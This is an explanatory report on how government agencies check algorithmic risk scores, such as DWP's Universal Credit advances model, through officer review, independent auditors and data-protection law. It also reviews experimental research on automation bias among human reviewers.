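# How Public Bodies Audit AI Risk Scores Through Human Review

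## What is a risk-scoring system, and who in government checks it?

A risk-scoring system is a computer program that ranks a public body's cases, such as benefit claims, tax returns, businesses or people, by how likely each one is to involve error, fraud, harm or non-compliance. Each case gets a risk score, which is a number or a category. The score comes either from a statistical model based on patterns in old cases or from fixed rules that officials wrote in advance. Staff then examine the cases that rank highest. Agencies usually promise that an officer will check each score against the evidence before anybody acts on it.

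*Artificial Intelligence and Regulatory Enforcement* (Karanicolas, 2024), a study for the body that advises US federal agencies on procedure, describes how the Securities and Exchange Commission uses machine learning to detect suspicious filings and insider trading. The Environmental Protection Agency is trying out automated selection of the facilities it inspects. *Information Law and Automated Governance* (Sales, 2023), a lecture by a UK Supreme Court justice, gives British examples, including a Home Office tool that looks for risks at the border and a Durham police tool that used 34 pieces of data to predict whether a person would offend within two years. A high score need not lead to an investigation. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a model to identify child maintenance arrangements likely to break down, so that caseworkers can step in early. The department estimates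 that this keeps an extra 715 cases a month out of arrears, according to the National Audit Office's *DWP is innovating to improve services for customers and value for taxpayers*.

Agencies adopt risk scores because they have far more cases than officers and want officers to focus on the cases most likely to have something wrong. DWP, in its fairness assessment *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), argues that doing nothing about fraud is not an option, and that demanding proof from every applicant would be inefficient and burden every honest applicant.

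### One case, from claim to recorded result

That assessment concerns a system in which a model scores requests for Universal Credit advances before the money goes out. Universal Credit is Britain's main benefit for people of working age, and new claimants who cannot wait for their first payment can ask for an advance. DWP paid 1.4 million advances in 2024–25, worth £0.8 billion. The system is unusually easy to follow, and DWP's official transparency record, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, covers each stage.

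DWP's analysts build the model from past requests. They pair the characteristics of each past claim with its outcome, and the software finds the combinations that tended to go with fraud. The training data also included past fraud referrals, according to UKAuthority's *NAO raises questions over DWP use of machine learning*. The model therefore learns from what staff recorded as fraud where they looked, which may differ from actual fraud. New Zealand's Ministry for Regulation warns regulators in *Responsible AI in Action* (2026) that a predictive system trained on inconsistent or unfair decisions will tend to repeat and amplify them.

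When somebody asks for an advance, the benefit system sends the claim data to the model in real time and gets back a probability that the request is fraudulent. If the probability is above a threshold, the request is labelled high risk. Setting the threshold is as much a policy choice as a technical one, because lowering it lets less fraud pass unexamined but sends officers more cases, including more innocent ones. DWP withholds most of the technical specification, including the model's architecture and how often it runs, under the freedom-of-information exemption for law enforcement.

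A request that scores above the threshold goes to a DWP employee. This selection is called a flag, and it proves nothing about the claimant. Fixed rules can also produce flags. *Algorithmic Accountability in the UK* (Currie and Spring, 2025) reconstructs from information requests how DWP also matches claimants' records against other agencies' records and sends the discrepancies to caseworkers. Banks will now check accounts against certain eligibility rules for DWP, and the department's *Government unleashes £1.2 billion crackdown as part of anti-fraud drive* cautions that a flag "does not indicate fraud or wrongdoing".

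The employee reviews all the relevant information and approves or declines the advance. DWP does not tell the employee the score or whether the model sent the case, and it mixes in random control cases. Applicants who are refused can appeal or apply again. The median wait for applicants who are flagged and then approved is a day longer than for those whose requests go through automatically.

DWP counts a flag as a "correct referral" if the officer went on to refuse payment, and the model is retrained on past outcomes of this kind. The officer's decision therefore settles the claim and also becomes the standard for judging the model's accuracy. If the officer wrongly refuses an honest applicant, the model's flag still counts as correct, at least until someone corrects the record.

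### The same process in numbers

A hypothetical agency receives 100,000 claims a year, of which 2,000 contain errors. Its model flags 5,000 claims, and 1,000 of these contain errors.

| | Error in the claim | Nothing wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,000 | 4,000 (false flags) | 5,000 |
| Not flagged | 1,000 (missed cases) | 94,000 | 95,000 |
| Total | 2,000 | 98,000 | 100,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged cases that have a problem, here 1,000 out of 5,000, or 20%. The detection rate is the share of all problem cases that the model flags, here 1,000 out of 2,000, or 50%. The 4,000 flagged claims with no problem are false flags, and the 1,000 problem claims that the model did not flag are missed cases.

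A 20% hit rate is ten times better than chance, because an officer who picked claims at random would find errors in only 2% of them. Even so, four in five of the people whom the officers examine have done nothing wrong. DWP's claim that its advances model is "around 3 times more effective" than a random control group is the same kind of ratio. Overall accuracy is close to useless here, because the invented model sorts 95,000 claims correctly, or 95%, while a model that flagged nobody would score 98%.

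The National Audit Office's October 2025 report, *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error*, says that 20% of claims in DWP's Targeted Case Reviews were found incorrect in 2024–25, against an expected 24%. The 20% matches the invented figure, but it is not the precision of a risk score, because DWP did not use algorithmic risk scoring to choose those cases, according to a minister's answer to a parliamentary question (Western, 2024, *Universal Credit*). The department has since begun testing a model to choose them, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*. If anything, the 20% is the baseline that the new model has to beat.

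### Why checking cases does not audit the system

Suppose the invented agency's officers review all 5,000 flagged files without a mistake, clearing the 4,000 false flags and correcting the 1,000 errors. They still would not find the 1,000 cases the model missed, and they could not tell from the flagged files how many there are. If the model had missed 9,000 cases instead, the officers would have seen the same files and recorded the same results. Precision would still be 20%, but the detection rate would be 10%, and the model would be only twice as good as chance.

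In officer validation, an officer checks one score against the evidence in the case. A system audit examines the entire process, meaning the data, the model, the threshold, the officers' review and the outcomes. Validating many individual cases does not amount to a system audit. Officers who see only flagged cases can find false flags, but however careful they are, they cannot find the cases the system missed.

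Statisticians call this difficulty the problem of selective labels, because an earlier decision determines which outcomes anyone observes. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces the name to a 2017 paper by Lakkaraju and colleagues, and the idea to medical work of 1983 on diagnostic tests whose accuracy researchers had measured only in patients that doctors chose to investigate further. The same problem arises in child protection hotline screening, the real-world case in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021), where the outcome comes to light only if a worker decides to look into the call. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that nobody can assess the accuracy of the humans or the machine on cases without an observed outcome. If a group's outcomes never enter the data, a model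 can learn about that group only by extrapolating from others, and the extrapolation may be wrong. Retraining on last year's flagged cases can leave the same gap in the data.

A system can be right about nearly every record it flags and still miss many that it should have flagged. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) examines a research dataset of postings labelled by an AI system. The label was about 95% precise, but it missed about 22 postings for every false positive, so an estimate that relied on it came out nearly 40% too low. The data did not come from a benefit office, but the same arithmetic applies there, and a reviewer who checked only the flagged records would see few errors and none of the misses.

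DWP is in a similar position. Sir Peter Schofield, then its most senior official, wrote to Parliament's Public Accounts Committee after a hearing in December 2025. In the letter, *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing* (Schofield, 2025), he reported that the advances model had identified around 7,000 requests over three years that staff went on to reject. He also wrote that the department had no formal random enquiry programme to measure what share of requests is fraudulent. It infers the total from wider statistics, and its estimate for 2024–25 ranges from £0 to £60 million, or up to 7.5% of the money advanced. Nobody can work out a detection rate from that estimate. The control cases mixed in with the referrals make it possible to compare the model with chance, but DWP evidently does not treat them as a measure of the total. The general remedy is a random control sample, a set of cases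 that the agency chooses by lot, whatever their scores, and examines in full.

### Three layers of checking

Checking in government happens in three places, and each has a different view of the process.

The accountable officer, the named official who has authority over the decision and answers for it, is closest to the claimant. The Ministry for Regulation says that the legally authorised decision-maker remains accountable, not the tool or its vendor. The officer knows the case better than any other reviewer, but sees only one file at a time and may slip into automation bias, the habit of following an automated output even when other evidence shows it to be wrong. Karanicolas warns that human review of automated decisions "is not always meaningful".

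The next check after the officer is the unit that runs and monitors the system. For the advances model, this is DWP's Integrated Risk and Intelligence Service, whose head is the senior responsible owner. An agency can see patterns across thousands of cases that no caseworker could notice. For example, DWP's 2025 assessment showed that the model referred non-UK nationals more often than UK nationals, although officers refused the two groups' flagged requests at equivalent rates. The department decided to retrain the model. The Ministry for Regulation wants internal governance groups to review how the human reviewers behave as well as what the software produces. The weakness of this layer is that the same organisation runs the model, reports its savings and judges whether it is fair.

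The outermost check comes from public bodies that do not answer to the agency and can examine both the model and the people checking it. Several kinds of body do this work, and their powers differ considerably.

A public audit institution, such as Britain's National Audit Office, checks whether the system works and is worth its cost. *The Comptroller and Auditor General's powers* (2016), published by the office, explains that its head decides whether and when to examine a department's use of resources. The *National Audit Act 1983* gives him access, at all reasonable times, to the documents he reasonably requires. In principle, these include case files, thresholds and test results. He reports to Parliament but does not overturn decisions.

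In the United States, inspectors general do much of this work. They sit inside federal agencies but are independent by law. Under the Inspector General Act of 1978, they can demand the agency's records and subpoena documents from outsiders, such as a contractor that built the model.

A data-protection authority checks whether the agency handles personal data lawfully. Article 58 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation lets such an authority demand information from an organisation, audit its data processing and, if necessary, ban that processing. Britain's Information Commissioner also enforces freedom of information law. In September 2025 the Commissioner ruled in *Department for Work and Pensions (DWP)* (ICO, 2025) that DWP could not withhold information about its AI tools under the exemption for material awaiting publication. The transparency record for the advances model appeared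 that December. Members of the public have no comparable power. DWP fully answered seven of the 51 requests that Currie and Spring studied.

An ombudsman investigates in response to complaints. Britain's Parliamentary Ombudsman can compel witnesses and documents much as a court can, though its investigations usually end in a recommendation. People wrongly flagged by a risk score have every reason to complain, but people whose overpayments were missed have none, so an ombudsman will hear about false flags and almost never about missed overpayments.

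An independent review may also lack depth. The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of EU citizens in Britain, looked into the advances model after reports of discrimination by nationality. Its staff visited DWP and saw classified material, and it closed the matter in August 2026. *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (IMA, 2026) gives an assurance that nationality is not a risk factor in the model and that the safeguards work. The IMA could not publish the details, and it relied in part on DWP's own fairness assessment and transparency record. The assurance about inputs is also limited because, as Sales points out, a model with no access to a characteristic can still rely on information associated with it. DWP had already reported the higher referral rate for non-UK nationals.

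### Scores that government uses and scores that it regulates

All of this assumes that the score belongs to the public body or to another body it can audit. An agency that ranks private companies for inspection still meets this condition, because it owns the score and decides which companies to inspect. It also holds the case files and employs the officers, so it can have someone examine unflagged cases to find out what the model misses.

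A regulator that checks scores used by the firms it supervises has a harder job. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision making mean* describes how the Information Commissioner's Office spoke with 30 employers about automated hiring between March 2025 and January 2026. Many of them were probably letting software make decisions about applicants without meaningful human involvement, and did not realise it. The regulator has no officers of its own in the hiring process and no case files to sample, so it has to get the evidence from firms that may not know a check is missing. A rejected applicant whom nobody interviewed also leaves even less of a record than an unflagged benefit claim.

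## What must an accountable officer do for a check to count?

An officer's check of a risk score counts if the evidence in the case could have changed the outcome. A signature alone does not show this, because it looks the same whether the officer spent an hour on the file or clicked "approve" after ten seconds. Regulators and courts in several countries have tried to define which checks count. They largely agree on what the officer has to do, but there is still a dispute over whether the officer or the senior official who runs the system should answer for the result.

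### The steps of a proper check

The guidance taken together implies six steps, though no law lists them one by one. In an invented example, a woman on a means-tested benefit declares earnings of £600 a month. A model flags her claim because tax records show £1,800 for March, and the file goes to an officer who can reduce or stop her payments.

The officer starts by reading the evidence, here the claimant's payslips, bank statements and declarations. Britain's data-protection regulator, the ICO, expects a reviewer to take into account the data and factors behind a decision, according to its draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). A screen showing only a name, a score and two buttons would not give the officer enough information to do this.

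The officer then compares the evidence with the score. The bank statement shows £600 for March, which doesn't match the tax record. To judge how much weight to give the flag, the officer has to know something about the model, and the ICO asks for training in its logic, outputs, limitations and risks. In the invented agency described earlier, four flags in five were false, and an officer who didn't know that could easily treat a flag as near-proof.

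The officer also has to look for information missing from the model's input. This file contains a scanned letter from the employer, explaining that payroll entered a colleague's wages against the woman's name and corrected the mistake in April. The model uses database fields, and its input did not include the letter. LexBlog's summary of the ICO's 2019 advice lists additional factors of this kind among the things a reviewer must consider.

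The officer then decides, and must have real power to depart from the score. Formal authority alone can have very little effect. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019) adds that reviewers need to be confident that nobody will penalise them for overriding the system. If a manager records every cleared flag as a lost saving, officers will soon notice that clearing flags counts against them. The officer must also decide before the agency changes any payments, while the decision can still affect the outcome.

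Finally, the officer writes down the reasons and signs. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automated Decision Making* (2025), a guide for Australian government agencies, recommends systems that require decision-makers to state and record their reasons in an auditable form. The reasons should cite the evidence in the case, such as "Tax record shows £1,800, bank statement shows £600, employer's letter confirms payroll error", because a note like "Reviewed, agree with system" could be written on any file.

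A later auditor was not in the room and has to work from whatever each step left behind.

| Step | What stays in the record | What an auditor can test with it |
|---|---|---|
| Read the evidence | A log of the documents opened, with times | Whether the officer opened the file, and for how long |
| Compare it with the score | The score, the threshold and the model version on that day | Whether the officer's findings match what the model predicted |
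| Consider what the model did not see | References to evidence that was not among the model's inputs | Whether reviews ever bring in anything new |
| Decide | The outcome, and whether it departs from the score | The override rate, by officer and by team |
| Record reasons | An explanation tied to named documents | Whether a second reader would reach the same result |
| Sign | A name, a post and a time | Whether the signatory had the legal power, and used it before the payment changed |

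Some of these traces are weak evidence on their own. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) suggests that experts could examine decision time stamps for signs that reviewers had stopped paying attention. But an officer can rightly clear an easy case in two minutes, and may open a document without reading it. The reasons are harder to fake in bulk, at least if an auditor compares them with the files.

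DWP's model for Universal Credit advances does not fully fit this sequence. The department's officers do not see the score, which prevents them from deferring to it but also from comparing it with the evidence. Only the department's analysts, who have both, can make that comparison. This trade-off seems reasonable, provided that the analysts do so.

### When the score is itself the decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Agencies have usually argued that this doesn't apply to them because an officer makes the decision and the computer only advises. A December 2023 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice made that argument much riskier to rely on.

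The CJEU case *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) is generally known as SCHUFA, after the German credit agency involved. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. When she asked the agency for her data, it told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its business partners, not SCHUFA, made the decisions about contracts.

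The court identified three conditions for Article 22 to apply: there must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have a legal or similarly significant effect on the person. The judges read "decision" broadly enough to include the calculation of a score. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's calculation was automatic. On the third condition, the German court had found that banks drew strongly on the score and that a poor one led to refusal in almost all cases. The score therefore played a determining role, so producing it counted as a decision under Article 22.

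A narrower reading would have left the woman unable to get an explanation from anyone. SCHUFA would have owed her none because it had made no decision, and the bank could not have given one because it did not know how the score worked. A public body that buys a model from a contractor and cannot inspect how it works could leave a claimant in much the same position.

The CJEU also held that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the person never invokes it. The prohibition does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has given explicit consent, or a law authorises the decision and provides suitable safeguards. A government agency would most naturally rely on the last exception, and the regulation's preamble mentions monitoring for fraud and tax evasion as purposes such a law may serve.

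According to Verfassungsblog (2023), a site for legal scholarship, the ruling rests on a factual finding about what lenders did with the score. A benefits agency therefore cannot settle whether the ruling applies just by including an officer in its written procedure. Suppose the invented agency's officers cut payments in 4,900 of the 5,000 flagged claims, although only 1,000 contain errors. The flag then determines the outcome in nearly every case. If they cut payments in about 1,000 claims, and mostly the right ones, the score has only determined which files they open. The court gave no percentage for "almost all cases", and its ruling concerned a score passed between separate organisations, so its application to an agency's in-house model is less certain. Even so, the override rate is now legal evidence as well as a management statistic.

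### The EU AI Act and the people around the officer

The EU's AI Act treats human review as a matter of product safety. Article 14 requires the provider of a high-risk system, the organisation that develops it, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Under Article 14(4)(b), the provider must also enable those people to remain aware of automation bias. Article 26(2) requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An agency that builds its own model generally has both sets of duties.

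Laux and Ruschemeier think this division poorly matches the psychology of automation bias. The provider controls the interface and the instructions, while the deployer controls the workload, the working environment and much of the training, all of which affect how readily people defer to a machine. Yet the Act mentions automation bias only among the provider's duties. They argue that deployers should also have to address it, to the extent that they control its causes. They also see a considerable risk that providers will treat their duty as a notification requirement and meet it with a paragraph in the manual, although they read the word "effectively" as requiring more.

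They also warn that a provider worried about liability for automation bias could design its system to make reviewers too sceptical. The agency and the claimants would then suffer when officers rejected correct outputs.

The duties will be hard to enforce even after they begin. One bad decision rarely shows automation bias, since an officer can be wrong for other reasons, and re-running the office's work as an experiment would cost too much. Laux and Ruschemeier expect litigants to rely on expert witnesses who study the conditions of review and the records that the Act requires. The National Law Review, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), reported that an amending law took effect on 27 July and postponed the high-risk duties. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 at the earliest for systems in listed fields such as public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 for AI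 built into regulated products. Until then, the EU will rely mainly on Article 22.

### Britain's new rule

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. According to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, the change took effect on 5 February 2026 and does not apply to earlier decisions. The old article prohibited solely automated decisions with significant effects unless an exception applied, whereas the new ones allow most of them if the organisation provides safeguards. The ICO describes the result as "a right of challenge with safeguards", as quoted in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance and Sets Expectations*.

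A decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Section 50A of the Data Protection Act, *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), applies the same words to police forces and other law-enforcement bodies.

Under the ICO's draft, the reviewer must be able to influence the outcome and must review it while that is still possible, as well as meeting the requirements for training, authority and attention to evidence already described. These criteria apply to every decision about a person, so spot checks are insufficient. An agency that reviewed one flagged file in fifty before acting on all of them would be making the other 49 decisions by machine. Designing the system or typing in the data does not count as involvement.

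An agency may think it complies when its human check comes too late. The ICO gives the example of an automated system freezing a bank account because of possible fraud, which can be a significant decision in its own right. By the same reasoning, an agency that automatically suspends a benefit when a model flags a claim may already have made a solely automated decision, even if an officer reviews the file carefully a week later. However, the ICO does not regard a system as making its own decision when it only applies a simple rule that a human has set, so some rule-based flags may fall outside these provisions.

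*What are the ADM safeguards?* (ICO, 2026) explains the four safeguards that Article 22C requires for solely automated decisions. The organisation must tell the person about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. The ICO distinguishes this intervention, which happens afterwards and at the person's request, from human involvement in the original decision. The organisation normally has a month to act on a request, and can take two more months if the case is complex. It should also monitor how often reviewers change decisions, because frequent changes may point to a fault in the system. That figure covers only the people who asked for a review, though.

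The reform removes one reason for having an officer in the process. Under the old rule, an agency could avoid the prohibition by giving a person a real part in the decision. Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026), a law firm's report for London's councils, predicted that this incentive would disappear for most processing. It would remain for sensitive data such as health records, which many benefit claims contain, because the tighter restrictions still apply there. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, written for employers, describes a choice between consistent human involvement and automation with the safeguards.

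For agencies that want to show real involvement, Shoosmiths points to a recent Austrian ruling. The court there gave weight to several controls:

- training advisers to make independent assessments
- routine human scrutiny of the results
- keeping records
- discussing outcomes with the people concerned
- a right to independent review
- moderation of the decisions taken

Most of these are things that only an organisation can arrange, however conscientious its staff.

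The British position may still change. The ICO issued its guidance for consultation in March 2026, and its *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) says a statutory code of practice will follow. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) refers to evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

### American and Australian duties

The main instrument in the United States is memorandum M-25-21, which the White House Office of Management and Budget issued to federal agencies in April 2025. It covers "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with legal, material, binding or significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test these systems before use, assess their impact, train the people who operate them and provide for human oversight and accountability. They had a year to put these practices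 in place. The results were mixed, and this report discusses them alongside the audits of tax and inspection systems.

"Principal basis" resembles the European court's "draws strongly", but human review has a different effect under the memorandum. In Europe and Britain, meaningful human involvement can take a decision outside the special rules. The memorandum makes human oversight one of the duties for a high-impact system, so adding a reviewer does not by itself release the agency from the others. An agency could still argue that the output is not a principal basis because its officers treat the score as one piece of evidence among many.

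Australia relies more on general administrative law, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman's guide explains how that law applies to computers. It warns about automating discretion. When a statute says that an official "may" do something, or must be satisfied that a person is "fit and proper", somebody has to weigh the circumstances, and a system that does this in advance can make the decision invalid. Australian courts have not settled whether an official must exercise every discretion personally, and agencies should get independent external legal advice before automating one. The guide also recommends that any law permitting automated decisions name a post with ultimate responsibility for them, such as the head of the department. From 10 December 2026, privacy legislation will also require agencies to state in their privacy policies what kinds of substantially automated decisions they make and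 what personal information they use.

### Challenging a rubber stamp in the English courts

A claimant in England who suspects that an officer merely approved the computer's answer can ask for judicial review, in which a court examines whether a public body acted lawfully. The court does not normally decide whether the body made the best decision. In *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review*, Kazim and Tomlinson (2023) identify several existing grounds for review that could apply, but note that the courts had not yet used them against automation bias.

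The most intuitive ground for challenging a decision is fettering of discretion. An official with a power to decide must actually exercise it, and cannot follow a rule or somebody else's view without thinking. *Automation Bias and Procedural Fairness* (Zerilli, Goñi and Masetti Placci, 2024) cites *Lavender*, a 1970 planning case in which the housing minister had refused permission to extract gravel because the agriculture minister objected. The court held that the housing minister had in effect handed over his decision. An official who defers to a risk score could be doing the same. The paper also distinguishes cases by who made the software. Officials who defer to an in-house algorithm may fetter their discretion, while those who defer to a contractor's product may be improperly delegating it to the developer.

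An officer who looks only at the score may also fail to take account of a relevant consideration, such as the employer's letter in the invented claim. An officer who uses a score for a purpose it wasn't built for may base the decision on an irrelevant consideration or a mistake of fact. For instance, a model's prediction that a claim deserves a closer look is weak evidence that someone lied.

A decision-maker must also take reasonable steps to find out the relevant facts. Lawyers call this the duty of inquiry and associate it with the *Tameside* case of 1977. An unopened bank statement in the file would strongly support a claimant's argument that the officer had not met this duty.

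Some of these grounds are much easier to prove than others. The woman with the payroll error can show the court a letter and a decision that ignores it, and doesn't have to explain why the officer ignored it. It is harder to prove that officers in general have stopped thinking, for example by showing that every claim marked high risk ends in refusal. Kazim and Tomlinson expect the proof to come from administrative data on patterns of decisions, but they don't take it for granted that the government will collect that data in enough detail or that anyone outside will obtain it. DWP's record of answering freedom-of-information requests is consistent with their doubts. An agency that keeps no record of overrides therefore makes itself harder to challenge.

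### Should the officer answer, or the owner of the system?

In May 2026 some financial regulators questioned whether having a person in the loop is much of a safeguard. Alexander (2026) reported in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the global financial system, suggested that retaining overall accountability was more important. On this view, the accountable person should be senior enough to change the system or switch it off.

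There are good reasons to place responsibility above the reviewing officer, who did not choose the model, the threshold or the number of files in the queue. The senior responsible owner of a system such as DWP's advances model can influence all three. Zerilli and colleagues go further and argue that if a system performs substantially better than people at a task, the agency should effectively bar staff from interfering with its outputs, because officers who overrule it can introduce errors.

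An agency cannot establish from flagged cases alone that the model is better than its officers. Until it has tested both on the same cases, it has no basis for telling staff to defer to the model. Even a model that is better on average would not have taken the employer's letter into account.

Zerilli and colleagues' review of research on AI in government also found some evidence in favour of accountable officers. Accountability mechanisms seemed to counteract some of the effects of automation bias, and people who had to answer for their decisions were less likely to take an algorithm's output at face value. Experiments on reviewers test this more directly. Where a statute gives an official discretion, the legal argument also favours accountable officers, because a senior owner who approves a model in January has not considered a claim that arrives in June. A department head who is nominally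 responsible for a million automated decisions can also approve them with as little scrutiny as a tired caseworker.

The two kinds of accountability address different failures, and an agency needs both. If the officer had the time, the training and the employer's letter, and cut the payments anyway, the officer should answer for it. If the agency allowed four minutes for a sixty-page file, the fault lies with whoever set that target, and blaming the officer would leave the target in place for the next claimant. The records in the table above help to distinguish these cases, which is a reason to keep the officer's review even for those who think responsibility belongs mainly with the agency's leaders.

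British agencies now have to decide whether to keep an officer in the original decision. Data-protection law lets them provide one only for people who object, as long as no sensitive data is involved and no statute reserves the judgement to an official. This would save a great deal of staff time, but no person would ever look at the case of a claimant who does not understand the letter or is too ill or frightened to reply.

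## Do reviewers catch wrong scores in experiments?

Reviewers catch some wrong scores, and how many depends heavily on what else they know about the case. Volunteers in online experiments, who see little besides the advice, often accept bad advice. Professionals who discuss a real family or read a full application seem harder to mislead, though the evidence comes from only a few places. The law relies on a trained officer with authority and a complete file to notice when a score is wrong. Experiments can test whether officers do, because the experimenter controls what people see.

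### The errors that experiments look for

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) divides automation bias into errors of commission and errors of omission. People make an error of commission when they act on a wrong output, and an error of omission when they fail to act because the system raised no alert. In the case of the claimant whose employer entered a colleague's wages against her name, an officer who cuts her benefit despite the employer's letter makes an error of commission. If another claimant has hidden earnings and the officer approves the claim because no flag appeared, that is an error of omission.

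Officers who see only flagged cases, as with Universal Credit advances, cannot make errors of omission because they never see the cases the system failed to flag. The risk is greater where staff look at every case, as in child protection, because a low score can falsely reassure them.

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject an automated output when it is right. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew relied on their own mistaken judgment instead.

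Selective adherence means following advice when it fits a stereotype and questioning it when it doesn't. *AI, Meet Human* (2024), a survey of research on joint human and machine decisions, describes overseers who hold stereotypes about a vulnerable group and either skip the check or confirm the stereotype. This error is hard to see in an agency's totals, because an officer who accepts every flag on claimants with foreign names and clears every flag on the others could have an ordinary override rate.

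Researchers also measure automation bias in different ways, which explains some of the apparent conflict between their results. Some give people wrong advice and count how often they follow it. Others give everyone the same advice but tell one group it came from an algorithm and the other that it came from a human expert. If people follow wrong advice equally often from either source, they show automation bias by the first measure but not by the second.

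### From flight simulators to civil servants

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick ran one of the best-known early experiments, *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). Participants did a simulated flight task, some with a computer that monitored the systems and recommended actions, and some without. The computer was very reliable but not perfect. People who had it did worse at monitoring than those who did not. They missed events that the computer failed to announce, and they followed its wrong recommendations even when their other instruments were correct.

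In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019), Ben Green and Yiling Chen asked online workers to make predictions about pretrial release and lending with an algorithm's help. The participants were poor judges of the algorithm's accuracy and of their own, and they did not rely on the algorithm more when it performed better.

Seeing an algorithm's prediction can also make a person's own prediction worse. *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022) examines data from a pretrial experiment in which people made a prediction, saw the algorithm's, and could then change their own. The person's first prediction was strictly more accurate than the algorithm's in 36% of cases. In 32% of those cases, or roughly one in nine of all predictions, the person made it worse after seeing the algorithm's. Even so, this arrangement produced the most accurate human predictions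 in the experiment, so the advice evidently helped more than it hurt.

In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc report three Dutch experiments that compared advice from an algorithm with the same advice from a human expert. Participants did not defer more to the algorithm in any of the three. In the second experiment, the 904 participants were more likely to follow advice that matched a group stereotype, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert. This pattern did not appear in the third, which used 1,345 civil servants. The researchers suggest that a recent national scandal over discrimination in childcare benefits had made officials more alert to such bias. If they are right, the result may not hold for civil servants who haven't recently seen a similar scandal.

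### When reviewers correct the wrong cases

Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, found that reviewers corrected the worst advice less often than better advice. Their 292 online participants did a prediction task and chose between a recommendation from an algorithm and one from another participant. Some had to accept the recommendation they chose, while others could adjust it.

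Participants chose the algorithm 66% of the time, although the human alternative was equally accurate. They were 7 percentage points more likely to choose it when they could adjust its result. But overall accuracy fell when they could. Participants were less likely to adjust the least accurate recommendations than the others, so they targeted errors less well than random selection would have.

The promise of human review made people more willing to use the algorithm but made the results worse, which is an awkward combination for a public body. Permission to correct a score was not enough to improve decisions. The participants were volunteers who had no case file to consult, so the experiment is weak evidence about officers who can check a score against a document such as a bank statement.

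*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments in which participants judged several defendants in relation to various crimes, with help from what they believed was an AI system. Incorrect help affected their judgments. The researchers also varied whether the help came before or after the participant's own judgment, which is relevant to how an agency might redesign its review.

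Experience in the relevant profession does not guarantee better oversight. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions with advice from either a fair or a biased AI system. The professionals followed the biased system as often as the fair one, according to a summary by the centre's EU Policy Lab (2025), whereas effective oversight would have led them to follow it less often. The fair system reduced gender bias in the final decisions but did not remove it.

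These professionals may have been careful and still missed the bias, because a reviewer who sees one recommendation at a time may have no way to tell that a system favours men.

### Cadets, the public and a two-way choice

Kahn and colleagues studied whether future officers would defer to a machine more or less than civilians. In May 2025 they surveyed 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared the cadets with 702 members of the public in nine countries who had done the same experiment in 2022. All 702 were aged 25 or under and had some university education.

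Participants decided whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They practised on five aircraft, then classified ten more, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds they received a recommendation after their first answer and could then change that answer. The experiment varied whether the recommendation came from an AI system or a human analyst, how much testing the source had supposedly undergone, and whether the advice was right. The main results cover only the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could check the advice against the picture.

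| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to wrong advice, as a share of all counted trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Switched to wrong advice, as a share of trials with wrong advice (adjusted estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Counted as rejecting correct advice, as a share of all counted trials | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The middle row is the most useful for judging oversight because it covers only trials in which the advice was wrong. Cadets followed wrong advice about one time in twelve, and the public nearly one time in five. Cadets were also almost twice as likely to change their answer when told the source had been thoroughly tested, while the young civilians treated tested and untested sources almost the same.

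Kahn and colleagues think that military education and exposure to AI may explain the gap between cadets and civilians, but they can't establish this. The surveys were three years apart, and AI tools became far more familiar in that time. The cadets also scored 77% in practice, while the civilians scored only 52%, barely better than guessing, so they had little reason to trust their own first answers. However, the gap persisted after a statistical adjustment for practice scores.

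The aversion figures are harder to interpret because the researchers counted people as following advice only if they switched to it. The aversion figure was 44% of all trials, and roughly half the counted trials had correct advice, so cadets failed to switch in nearly nine out of ten of those. Many of them presumably didn't switch because they already had the right answer.

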